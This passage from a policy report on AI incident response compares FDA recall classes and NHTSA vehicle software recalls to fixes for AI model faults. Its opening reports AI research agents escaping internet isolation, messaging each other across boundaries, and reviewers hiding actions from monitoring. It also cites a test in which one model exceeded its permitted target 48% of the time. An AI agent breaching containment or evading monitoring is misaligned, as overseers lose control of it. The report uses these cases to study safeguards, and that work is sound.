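|---|---|---|---|
| Agents can't reach the internet | Escapes from May to July and on 20 September | OpenAI cut the whole research cluster off from the internet | OpenAI's own agents found further routes, which it closed |
| Agents can't communicate with one another | The message boards | OpenAI began removing shared services and tightened isolation | Its agents found ways across the boundaries, which it closed |
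| Staff will notice in time | The July break-in | OpenAI monitors all frontier training and evaluations | An alert within 15 minutes on 20 September, but outside reviewers found a way to hide actions |
| Staff can stop a run | The failed automatic stop on 20 September | A central control stops further output within 35 seconds of an order | OpenAI's own figure for the stopping time |

The central shutdown control fixes more than the stop that failed, because OpenAI built it into the systems that run the models and no longer depends on each research project to provide its own way of shutting down. Cutting off the whole cluster from the internet also narrows its permitted uses, since it rules out training on tasks that need live websites. OpenAI now concedes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

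It is harder to say whether the models themselves have improved. OpenAI used the July incident to build a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*. The test fills a gap, and it catches the old model, as it should. Astra's zero is good evidence only if neither the test cases nor close copies of them were used in its training. In November OpenAI wrote that it still can't fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research and therefore depends heavily on security and sandboxing.

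OpenAI also lost time against its competitors during the pauses. On 1 December it proposed that developers agree on shared capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's post. OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal leaves open where the threshold would lie and what a developer would have to do to pass.

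## Can recall classes set the size of the response?

OpenAI could justify pausing its training after its agents had attacked another company, but nobody would expect a pause after a chatbot picks up an irritating phrase. For the cases in between, AI developers have no agreed way to decide how much to do. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates food, medicines and medical devices, faces a similar problem with recalls. It sorts them into three classes, under guidance that dates from 1978.

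### What counts as a recall

The Code of Federal Regulations (2016) defines a recall as a firm's removal or correction of a product already on the market, when the FDA considers that the product breaks the law and would take legal action over it. A correction means repairing, adjusting, relabelling or inspecting the product wherever it happens to be. If the maker of a faulty infusion pump updates its software while the pump stays on the ward, that can be a recall, even though nothing goes back to the factory. (The same goes for software updates to cars.)

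A market withdrawal involves the same kinds of action, but for a minor violation or no violation. If the product has never left the firm's control, the action is called a stock recovery.

In the FDA's terms, OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt was a correction, and the rollback was a removal of the faulty version. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was more like a stock recovery, since no customer had the model. One clear advantage of these terms over "update" is that a firm can't avoid the word "recall" by making the repair remotely.

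The FDA already recalls some AI products. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the agency's recall records for the AI-enabled medical devices it had cleared. They note that nearly all these devices reach the market by a route that doesn't require prospective testing on people. General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside this system, so applying recall classes to them is only an analogy.

### How the FDA grades the hazard

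The class depends on how likely the product is to harm someone's health, and how badly:

- Class I: there is a "reasonable probability" that using the product, or being exposed to it, will cause serious harm or death.
- Class II: the product may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or there is a remote probability of serious harm.
- Class III: the product is not likely to harm anyone's health.

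Class II therefore covers two quite different situations, a product that gives many people a rash and one that might, very rarely, kill somebody.

A committee of FDA scientists evaluates the hazard before the agency assigns a class. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* lists six factors the committee must consider: whether the product has already caused disease or injury; whether existing conditions could add to the danger; how the hazard differs between groups such as children and surgical patients; how serious the hazard is; how likely it is to occur; and what its immediate and long-term consequences would be. The committee must pay particular attention to the people at greatest risk.

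FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* includes the worksheet the committee fills in. Members rate the probability as "every time", "reasonable probability", "remote", "unlikely" or "unknown". They also record whether users could easily spot the problem, and whether any accepted off-label use would put more people at risk. Under the accompanying guidance, they compare the number of injuries with the number of people using the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) makes the same point about AI, that a raw count of incidents can't show whether one system is more harmful than another or just more widely used.

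The European Union's method for consumer products relies more on numbers. Assessors describe the steps by which a product could injure someone, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the probabilities. They then combine the result with the severity of the injury to get a level of risk. This makes it easier to see where two assessors disagree, but the final figure can look more precise than the guesses behind it.

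FDA staff have five working days to recommend a class after the firm has supplied its information. The committee normally has two more to evaluate the hazard, and the agency usually settles the class within another two. The firm can start its recall without waiting for a class. OpenAI rolled back the GPT-4o update within five days of starting to release it, so a class would have come too late to influence that decision. A class is more useful for deciding what to do after the first containment.

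### Depth, warnings and checks

The firm or the FDA then draws up a recall strategy. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recalls (Including Product Corrections)*, the strategy should account for the hazard evaluation, how easily people can identify the product and notice its fault, how much of the product remains unused, and whether essential products will stay available.

The first is depth, meaning how far down the distribution chain the recall goes. A Class I recall generally extends to consumers, a Class II recall to shops and a Class III recall to wholesalers.

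The strategy also specifies whether to warn the public. The FDA reserves public warnings for urgent situations where other ways to stop people from using the product seem inadequate. A warning can go to everyone through the news media or to a particular group, such as doctors.

Finally, the firm runs effectiveness checks to find out whether its customers received the notice and acted on it. At Level A it contacts all of them, at Level B more than 10%, at Level C 10%, at Level D 2%, and at Level E none. FDA staff may then audit a sample.

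The FDA tells its staff that every recall is unique and that the recall strategy does not necessarily depend on the class. Effectiveness checks don't establish whether the repair works, since a firm could reach every customer with a useless fix.

A developer that hosts its own model can change it for everybody at once and check its server logs to see which version is answering. So reaching the product is usually much easier than reaching the people who have already relied on the old version. Unlike a drug company collecting unused pills, the developer can't take back advice that people have already followed.

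### Three AI incidents, graded

The table below applies the FDA's six factors to three incidents, which range from trivial to deadly. In the first, an update makes a chatbot end its answers with teasing phrases of the kind OpenAI reduced in March 2026. The second is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the third, which is invented, an update makes a general-purpose chatbot confuse a single dose of a children's medicine with the daily total.

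| Factor | Teasing phrases | GPT-4o update | Wrong doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries so far | None | Screenshots of bad advice, but no publicly confirmed injury when OpenAI acted | Two children in hospital |
| Conditions that add to the danger | None | Psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts | Low body weight, liver or kidney disease, other medicines |
| Groups most at risk | None in particular | Isolated people, teenagers, anyone seeking emotional support | Infants and small children |
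| Seriousness | Annoyance | Usually slight, possibly fatal | Possibly fatal |
| Likelihood of harm | Close to zero | Unknown | Tiny for the average user, much higher for a child whose parent follows a wrong answer |
| Consequences | Some lost patience | Bad decisions at first, then possibly entrenched delusions or dependence | Poisoning within hours, perhaps permanent damage |

The teasing phrases would normally call for a market withdrawal. If the developer had publicly promised that its chatbot wouldn't do this, one could argue for Class III. The developer can change the model for everyone, mention it in the release notes and do nothing more. A script can check the fix in minutes by counting the phrases in a sample of replies before and after. But a change of tone may become harmful. Before the GPT-4o update came out, some of OpenAI's testers were more worried about its tone and style than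 anything else. FDA committees have to re-evaluate a hazard promptly when new data on injuries arrive, and a developer should do the same when complaints about tone start to mention medication.

The GPT-4o update is harder to classify. It probably did most of its 500 million weekly users no lasting harm, and on the Sunday OpenAI acted, nobody could have shown a reasonable probability of serious harm. But some users were at much greater risk. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's later estimate that about 0.07% of weekly users show signs of conditions such as psychosis or mania. If the share was similar in April 2025, that would be 350,000 people, and praise for a delusion could be dangerous to any of them. Class II seems right on the evidence available that Sunday, because it includes a remote probability of serious harm. The update should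 have moved to Class I if reports then came in that it had encouraged people to stop their treatment.

The response should still have gone deeper than a Class II recall usually does. Users are badly placed to notice a chatbot's flattery, since a flattering answer looks like a good one. OpenAI explained the episode in blog posts, which probably reached mostly people who follow AI news. It could have used a notice inside ChatGPT to warn everyone who used it that week that its advice might have been too agreeable, especially about health and major decisions. It would have been worth telling crisis lines and psychiatrists too. The notice would have needed careful wording, because telling a paranoid man that his chatbot has been deceiving him may make him worse. For a similar reason, the FDA delays public notice of certain drug and device recalls when the news could cause patients harmful anxiety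 and they should speak to a doctor first.

OpenAI could confirm from its logs that the restored version was answering everyone. It could not as easily tell whether the rollback had worked in conversations that began with the faulty version. When a user reopens one, the restored version reads the earlier flattery and may keep flattering the user. OpenAI would need to sample both these conversations and new ones, and compare how often the model flatters people in each.

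For the wrong doses, suppose that the chatbot has 40 million weekly users and that 1% of them ask about a dose. It gives 0.5% of those a dangerous answer, 10% of the parents who get one follow it without checking, and 5% of the children concerned come to serious harm. Multiplied together, as in the European method, these give a probability of:

0.01 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.00000025

The weekly risk per user is only one in four million, but with 40 million users that means ten seriously injured children every week.

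The probability also depends on whom the developer counts. It is one in 40,000 among people who ask about a dose, and one in 200 among those who receive a dangerous answer. A drug company with a bad batch would use something like the one in 200 figure, because only people who take pills from that batch are exposed to the fault. A model has no batches, and every answer about doses carries a small chance of the fault. A developer that includes people asking for recipes in the average can make almost any hazard look remote. This incident belongs in Class I. A line in the terms of use saying that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice shouldn't change that, since it's well known that people ask for it anyway.

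The developer should switch off answers about doses before anyone discusses the class. It should then write to every user who asked about a dose while the fault was live, because it can't reliably pick out the 2,000 who got a dangerous answer. That means writing to 400,000 users for each week of the fault. Poison centres and paediatricians also need to know, as do companies that have built their own products, such as a pharmacy app, on the model. Those companies have to tell their own customers, which the FDA calls a sub-recall. Under AFDO's *RRT Best Practices Manual* (2025), a guide to food recalls, investigators have to decide whether a product that a firm made with a recalled ingredient needs recalling as well. The same question would arise for leaflets that a clinic had used the chatbot to write.

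This calls for Level A checks, in which the developer counts who has opened the message and tries again with those who haven't. To check the repair, pharmacists would grade answers to new questions about doses, in several languages and units. By the rule of thumb, 600 answers without a dangerous error would show only that the rate had fallen below the old 0.5%, so the developer would need many more to show that such errors had become rare. The chatbot should still tell a frightened parent what to do about an overdose. *AI Debris* (2026) recommends naming an officer who stays responsible for the risk that remains after a withdrawal. If the developer removes dosing answers for good, that risk would include parents still using a saved answer.

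Few other people would be looking for these injuries. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review failures of clinical AI, including near misses and inappropriate medication recommendations, much as they review deaths. But the proposal covers tools that clinicians use, not the consumer chatbots that parents consult at home.

### Severity scales for AI incidents

Several scales for AI incidents already exist, though none works quite like a recall class. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately, each from 0 to 5. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents from the tracker and warns that the levels only rank harms. The step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 4 to 5, so an average of such ratings doesn't mean much.

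A scale is also of little use if nearly everything gets the same rating. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of its incidents involving automated vehicles as negligible or minor, and only three reached "substantial".

Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed proposal, a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Assessors first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. They immediately escalate three kinds of event, even if no one has been harmed: help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control. Assessors then group incidents that share a root cause, rate the harm, and consider whether it crosses borders or is irreversible. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a failure mode that other systems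 may share. Assessors label each incident "escalate", "alert" or "discard".

When Gomez and colleagues tried this on ten incidents, the scale worked poorly for psychological harm. Neither the mental health incidents involving chatbots nor the sexualised images from Grok reached Level 4, "severe", in any category, although regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the method has no way of adding those scores up. The paper still records both as "escalate" after grouping related cases, so the assessors must have relied partly on their own judgement. Gomez and colleagues suggest raising the severity when the victims are especially vulnerable, much as the FDA's committee considers the groups at greatest risk. For harm that never stops entirely, they suggest watching for an abnormal rise in its rate.

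Legal thresholds can be much cruder than Class I, which has no minimum number of victims. According to Gomez and colleagues, an incident meets a threshold in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys property worth more than $1 billion. At ten children a week, the dosing fault would take six weeks to meet that threshold, even if all the injuries counted as one incident.

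Recall powers over AI are also uneven. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Act expressly tasks authorities with responding to serious incidents, through measures such as recall, only for systems it classes as high-risk. For general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, it leaves comparable action to the European Commission's discretion. In the United States, the FDA is considering a new way of grading medical devices that use generative AI on two axes, which Applied Clinical Trials (2026) describes as how independently the device acts and how much harm would follow from relying on a wrong output. This scheme would grade a device before anything has gone wrong, and neither axis measures how often its outputs are wrong.

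### Where the analogy strains

The probability of harm is often unknown. The FDA's worksheet has one box for that and another for hazards that can't be assessed with current data, but no recall class covers either case. A developer could mark the incident as unclassified, respond as if the more serious of the plausible classes applied, and set a date for deciding. FDA committees meet at least every two weeks while new data keep arriving, which seems a sensible interval. Assuming the more serious class will sometimes lead to an overreaction. If Anthropic was right about the Fable 5 jailbreak, users lost the model for most of a month over a minor problem.

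Some users also provoke failures on purpose. The FDA's committee considers whether injuries came from misuse, but mostly has in mind patients who took a product wrongly. In a jailbreak, the user gets what they wanted and someone else may get hurt. The number of past attempts is a poor guide to future ones, because a method one person finds can spread across the internet by the next day. The scale Anthropic is drafting with other companies suits jailbreaks better, since it includes how much effort a jailbreak takes and how easily others could find it.

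A single model also has thousands of uses, and a fault that is trivial in one can be deadly in another. A model that agrees with everything is a nuisance when it writes advertising slogans, but dangerous in a counselling app. The FDA assigns a class to each product in a recall, so products made with the same contaminated ingredient can get different classes. A developer could likewise grade each use of a model separately and shut down only the dangerous ones. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for ways to limit the disruption to services built on a model when its developer has to shut it down, and grading by use is one such way. But a developer can only do this if it knows what its customers use the model for, and with business customers it often doesn't.

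### Grading what an incident reveals

The most serious limitation of a recall class is that it measures only the hazard. The agent's note that disproved OpenAI's claim about isolation in May 2026 would not have received a class, since it involved no product on the market and hurt nobody.

The FDA does look into causes, but separately. According to FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual 2022* (2022), the agency may send inspectors to find the root cause of a Class I recall or a significant Class II one. They verify the firm's explanation and check whether its corrective action goes far enough. This is close to reopening a safety argument, but the hazard class largely determines which firms get inspected. A Class III fault would probably not lead to an inspection, even if it revealed that a test was useless.

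Other industries give more weight to harmless events that serve as warnings. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator requires reports of many events that never came close to causing harm. In 2024, one utility had to report that a secondary containment facility had been inoperable for eight hours. The paper proposes a similar system for AI that defines incidents in relation to the safety claims a developer has made.

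AI developers need a second grade of this kind. It could be low if the developer had already measured and accepted the failure, medium if the failure defeats the grounds for a single claim, and high if it defeats a ground that several claims share. The GPT-4o update would be Class II for hazard but high for what it revealed, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and had relied on users' approval, which was likely to reward it. The wrong doses would be Class I for hazard, but their second grade would be only medium if the cause was one faulty table in the training data. It would be high if they happened because nobody tests medical answers after an update.

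Adding the two grades into a single score would lose this information. The GPT-4o update and the faulty table could get the same score, although the first mainly requires better release tests and the second requires 400,000 urgent messages. There is some precedent for keeping such judgements separate. FDA doctors assess whether a recall would cause a drug shortage, but this isn't supposed to affect the hazard grade.

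A second grade would reward developers for making as few claims as possible, a problem that *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* concedes its own proposal has. A company that has never claimed anything about long conversations has no such claim to defeat. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring certain claims from everyone.

Developers may also give the wrong grade, especially early on. OpenAI's on-call staff, who saw no need to stop the run on 27 June, would probably have graded the discovery of the message board low. Gomez and colleagues escalate a few events, such as stolen weights, without waiting for harm, so that the response to them doesn't rely on that sort of judgement. A developer could do the same with the second grade by deciding in advance that any confirmed breach of isolation counts as high.

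## What have recalls of automated vehicles shown about software fixes?

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has a formal procedure for investigating whether a recall solved the problem. Unlike the FDA, it doesn't sort recalls into hazard classes. It has opened such investigations into driving software from Tesla and from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Both companies fix their cars by sending out new software, much as an AI developer updates a model it hosts.

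### How a vehicle recall works

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation usually starts with a preliminary evaluation, prompted by complaints, crash reports or a news story. If the problem looks serious, the office moves on to an engineering analysis, with more data and testing. The manufacturer can decide at any point that its product has a safety defect. If it refuses to do so, NHTSA can order a recall.

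The manufacturer then files a defect report giving the number of vehicles affected, the defect, the danger, the remedy, and what the company learned and when. Normally the manufacturer also notifies owners and tells NHTSA every quarter how many vehicles it has repaired.

When crashes or complaints continue after the repair, NHTSA can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency may find that the remedy was adequate, or the query may lead to another recall.

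A company that owns its whole fleet can repair its software before issuing a recall. Waymo finished one software update in December 2024 and decided to recall the old software the following May. The recall did not change how the cars drove, but it created a public record of what had been wrong and what Waymo said it had fixed, which NHTSA can compare with later events.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA examined roughly 1,000 crashes over two years and found that Autopilot gave drivers a false sense of security and was easy to misuse, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*. IoT World Today's *Tesla Faces New Probe Into Autopilot Recall* reports that at least 13 of the crashes were fatal.

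Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023, after meetings with NHTSA that began in October. It covered about two million vehicles, nearly every Tesla in the United States. Tesla conceded in its defect report that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It didn't accept NHTSA's findings about the crashes, but agreed to add more warnings and alerts (Electrek, 2024).

In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot because of the recall, and at the same time opened a query into whether the recall had worked. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. NHTSA also tested the cars with the driver-monitoring camera covered, and was "unable to identify a difference" between when the warnings began before the update and when they began after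 it. The agency was concerned that the owner had to opt in to part of the remedy and that a driver could easily reverse it.

The 20 crashes are fairly weak evidence by themselves. With two million cars, some would have crashed even with an excellent remedy, and the count doesn't show whether crashes had become rarer. The camera test is stronger evidence against the remedy, because it suggests that in those conditions the update didn't change when the car began to warn the driver.

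Tesla's remedy increased the number of warnings, but drivers can learn to ignore warnings, and Autopilot's safety depends on drivers paying enough attention to take over in time. By the end of 2025, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 vehicles, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That completion rate is high, but it doesn't answer the question NHTSA asked in 2024. It is unclear whether the agency has since reached a conclusion.

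### Waymo's gates and chains

NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo in May 2024, after its driverless cars had hit gates, chains and parked vehicles and had apparently disobeyed traffic controls. Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo said new software had "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figure. It attributed the collisions to how the cars detected the objects or how they responded after detecting them, which barely narrows down the cause.

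NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2025, citing this recall and an earlier one, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The earlier recall followed a collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley. Waymo had updated its software and its map within two weeks of that crash.

Each of these recalls dealt with one type of object, first poles and then barriers. NHTSA had been concerned more broadly that the cars were hitting "clearly visible objects", and a software fix for gates doesn't establish that a car will avoid a fallen ladder. But none of Waymo's later recalls described below involved a gate or a chain, so the narrow fix may well have done what Waymo said it would.

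### Waymo and the school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo's defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces this to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The software includes features that stop the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and moved off to clear the way. Both rules are sensible, but the software wrongly put clearing the way for the bus ahead of stopping for it.

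Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix that prioritized staying stopped for the bus. The fix removed a cause, so it went deeper than a symptom patch.

Violations continued. The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 by 20 November. Five came after Waymo wrote to reassure the district about its updates on 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the new software yet, but that can't explain the twentieth citation, which the district reported as of 1 December and said came after the fix (CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025)). The district said Waymo refused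 its request to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses.

On 2 December, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles. It linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin alone had issued 20, so at least eight had another cause or Waymo had not yet linked them to the fault. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by late January, some of them after the recall, and that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025.

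NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes one of these later violations. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus picking up children in Austin. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out.

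The November fix may have worked that morning, since the car stopped and stayed stopped until a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. But the claim that Waymo's vehicles obey school-bus signals depends on the remote assistants as well as the software, and the recall remedy addressed only the software.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed the remedy. But 19 of the first 23 violations in Austin date from before 20 November 2025, so NHTSA must be counting later incidents, other places, or both.

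Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). This is decent evidence of improvement. Waymo has said its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If we assume 2,000 a week and about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November, that makes 40,000 encounters. By the rule of three, no violations in that many encounters would put the rate below about one in 13,000. The true rate could be higher, because many buses have no camera and unrecorded violations lead to no citations. But if citations continued until March, the November 2025 update was not enough, and whatever ended them probably came later.

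### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo made several rounds of fixes for freeway construction zones in 2026. In April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of such closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking off a closed lane.

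Waymo again restricted freeway driving, this time until it could find the root causes. It found that the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding another hazard. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and its remedy was broader than the April remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists better recognition of construction zones, a higher priority for staying out of them, lower speeds whenever the car might be in one, and more help from remote assistants. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

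On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it. The June remedy had included a better response to emergency vehicles, but only where the car detected that it might be in a construction zone.

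California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company suspended freeway service elsewhere too. On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes while it was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo stopped the activity and admitted the defect before it had a fix, which reversed the usual order.

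Waymo's cars can stay on city streets near schools while NHTSA works on its query, but they can't return to California's freeways until Waymo has shown that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other conditions (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). That is a general claim, so showing that the cars now handle the Route 101 closure would not be enough.

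The school-bus and freeway faults also have something in common. In both, the software could give another goal priority over a signal to stop or stay out. Waymo may have looked for other conflicts of this kind after finding the first one, but neither defect report mentions such a search. If it had tested in December 2025 whether any other goal could override a closure or a stop signal, it might have found part of the freeway problem before its cars did. (That is easier to suggest in hindsight, and it wouldn't have helped with the cars that failed to recognise the construction at all.)

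### What a low crash rate answers

Waymo has often replied to these incidents by citing its overall safety record. In December 2025 it claimed five times fewer injury-related crashes than human drivers and twelve times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By November 2026 it was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes. These are the company's figures, but the Los Angeles Times found a falling crash rate per mile in its own analysis of federal data (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

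If Waymo's cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, taking them all off the road would probably cause more injuries. Human drivers are also bad at stopping for school buses. Five of the six vehicles that passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January weren't Waymo's.

But crash rates can't show whether the cars obey school-bus signals. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled, so the resulting violations added nothing to its crash rate. If one illegal pass in 1,000 ended with a car hitting a child (an invented figure), there would be a 98% chance of no such collision in twenty passes (0.999^20), and the crash rate would be the same as if every car had stopped. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, mostly nowhere near school buses.

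Waymo's chief safety officer seemed to accept this when he announced the school-bus recall. He cited the pedestrian figure but added that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). A more relevant reply would compare Waymo with human drivers at the same task. If its cars passed stopped school buses less often than people do, that would matter a great deal to a regulator deciding whether to suspend the service, but it would still be a weaker claim than saying the cars obey the signals.

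On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. She had minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her, and that its model predicted an attentive human would have hit her at about 14. This comparison seems to assume that the human would have started at the same speed as the car. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, so a careful driver might already have been going more slowly. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave around schools at such times.

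### Measurements that can show a claim is false

Dynamic safety cases take their safety performance indicators partly from work on autonomous vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on the safety of these vehicles, uses the term strictly, so that crossing an indicator's limit shows that the attached claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

The table gives some possible indicators for the cases above.

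| Claim | Indicator | Incidents it would count |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays stopped for a school bus with active signals | Illegal passes per 10,000 encounters | The Austin and Atlanta violations |
| Remote assistants correctly identify bus signals | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions, checked against video | The answer of 12 January |
| The car stays out of closed freeway lanes | Entries per million freeway miles | The closures in Phoenix and the Bay Area |
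| Drivers using Autopilot watch the road | Share of driving time spent looking away for more than a few seconds | Inattention, whether or not it ends in a crash |

Suppose Waymo had set a limit of one illegal pass per 10,000 encounters, and its cars met 3,000 school buses a week. A fleet exactly at that limit would average 0.6 illegal passes in two weeks, and the chance of five or more would be about one in 2,500. Austin counted five in the fifteen days after Waymo's letter of 5 November, so with these numbers the claim was false by 20 November at the latest, regardless of the crash rate. Waymo could have used that result to suspend driving at school times until the indicator was back within the limit.

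Waymo evidently measured something similar, because its engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the number of school buses its vehicles passed. When Waymo's Safety Board considered the recall, it reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That is useful context, but a company that chooses its standard after seeing its own figures can choose one it meets. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to excuse the result.

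The second row shows why one indicator for the whole claim isn't enough. A single wrong answer from a remote assistant would hardly change the number of illegal passes per 10,000, but routine checks of the assistants' answers might show that they were often wrong. Indicators also cover only the claims that somebody thought to write down. Few people would have thought to measure what led to Waymo's other recall that November. A car obeyed an officer directing traffic by hand until something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed.

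### What carries over to language models

A developer of language models could adopt much of this without waiting for a regulator. It could publish a report on each serious fault that gives the cause, the remedy and the claim the remedy is supposed to restore, and name a date for someone outside the team to check whether that claim is true. In the United States, ordinary chatbot faults have no equivalent of the recall query, so if the developer doesn't arrange this check, nobody else is required to.

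The remote assistant's mistake also matters for the self-harm chatbot. If the chatbot passes difficult conversations to a human moderator, its safety depends on what the moderator sees and how often they are right, and retraining the model won't improve either. Tesla's remedy is similar to any chatbot safeguard that users can switch off, and the people who most need such a safeguard may be the first to disable it.

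Counting failures is much harder with a chatbot. The law defines what a driver must do at a stopped school bus, and anyone watching the video can see whether the car did it. Sycophancy has no such definition, and the graders in the study by Kirgis, Hawriluk and their co-authors agreed only moderately about it and similar behaviours. The school district also had its own cameras, so it could show that violations continued after Waymo said it had fixed them. Most chatbot conversations are private and the developer holds almost all the records, so the man's sister could report only the conversation she found.

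A period without incidents is also weaker evidence that a fix worked for a chatbot under attack than for a car. Nobody is trying to trick Waymo's cars into passing school buses, so several months without a citation are fairly good evidence that the cars have improved. But jailbreakers deliberately look for whatever a fix missed.

Software also reaches far more people through a chatbot than through a robotaxi. The faulty school-bus release ran on 3,067 cars, and the fix began about six weeks after the first known violation. OpenAI sent its sycophantic update to hundreds of millions of users in two days. An indicator that takes weeks to cross its limit would be of little use at that speed, so the developer needs to measure it on a small share of users before releasing the update to everyone else.

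## Why might a company prefer a quiet fix to admitting that a safety claim was wrong?

In 2023 Tesla agreed to change Autopilot's warnings without accepting NHTSA's findings about the crashes. Chatbot developers can fix a problem while admitting even less, because they usually don't have to file a defect report.

Suppose the self-harm chatbot's engineers have worked through the six steps for reopening a safety argument. They write in their draft that the main safety claim was false, and that the claims about eating disorders, delusions and medical symptoms have lost their support too. The company's lawyers ask to read it first. They don't mind the 50-message limit or the retraining, but the document worries them because the man may sue, and so may anyone who gets hurt later.

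### What a jury may hear about a repair

If repairing a product counted as admitting fault, companies would have a reason to leave dangerous products unrepaired. American judges have long worried about this. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Guide to Evidence Section 407. Subsequent remedial measures* (2026) cites an 1891 case in which a court excluded evidence of precautions the defendant took after a trench collapsed.

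Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a step that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the injured person can't use that step to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main purpose is to avoid discouraging safety improvements. Courts also want juries to judge a company by what it knew, or should have known, before the accident. The rule originally mentioned only negligence and culpable conduct, and federal courts disagreed about whether it applied to defective products until a 1997 amendment settled the matter (McQuillan, 2023, *Limiting Limited Liability*).

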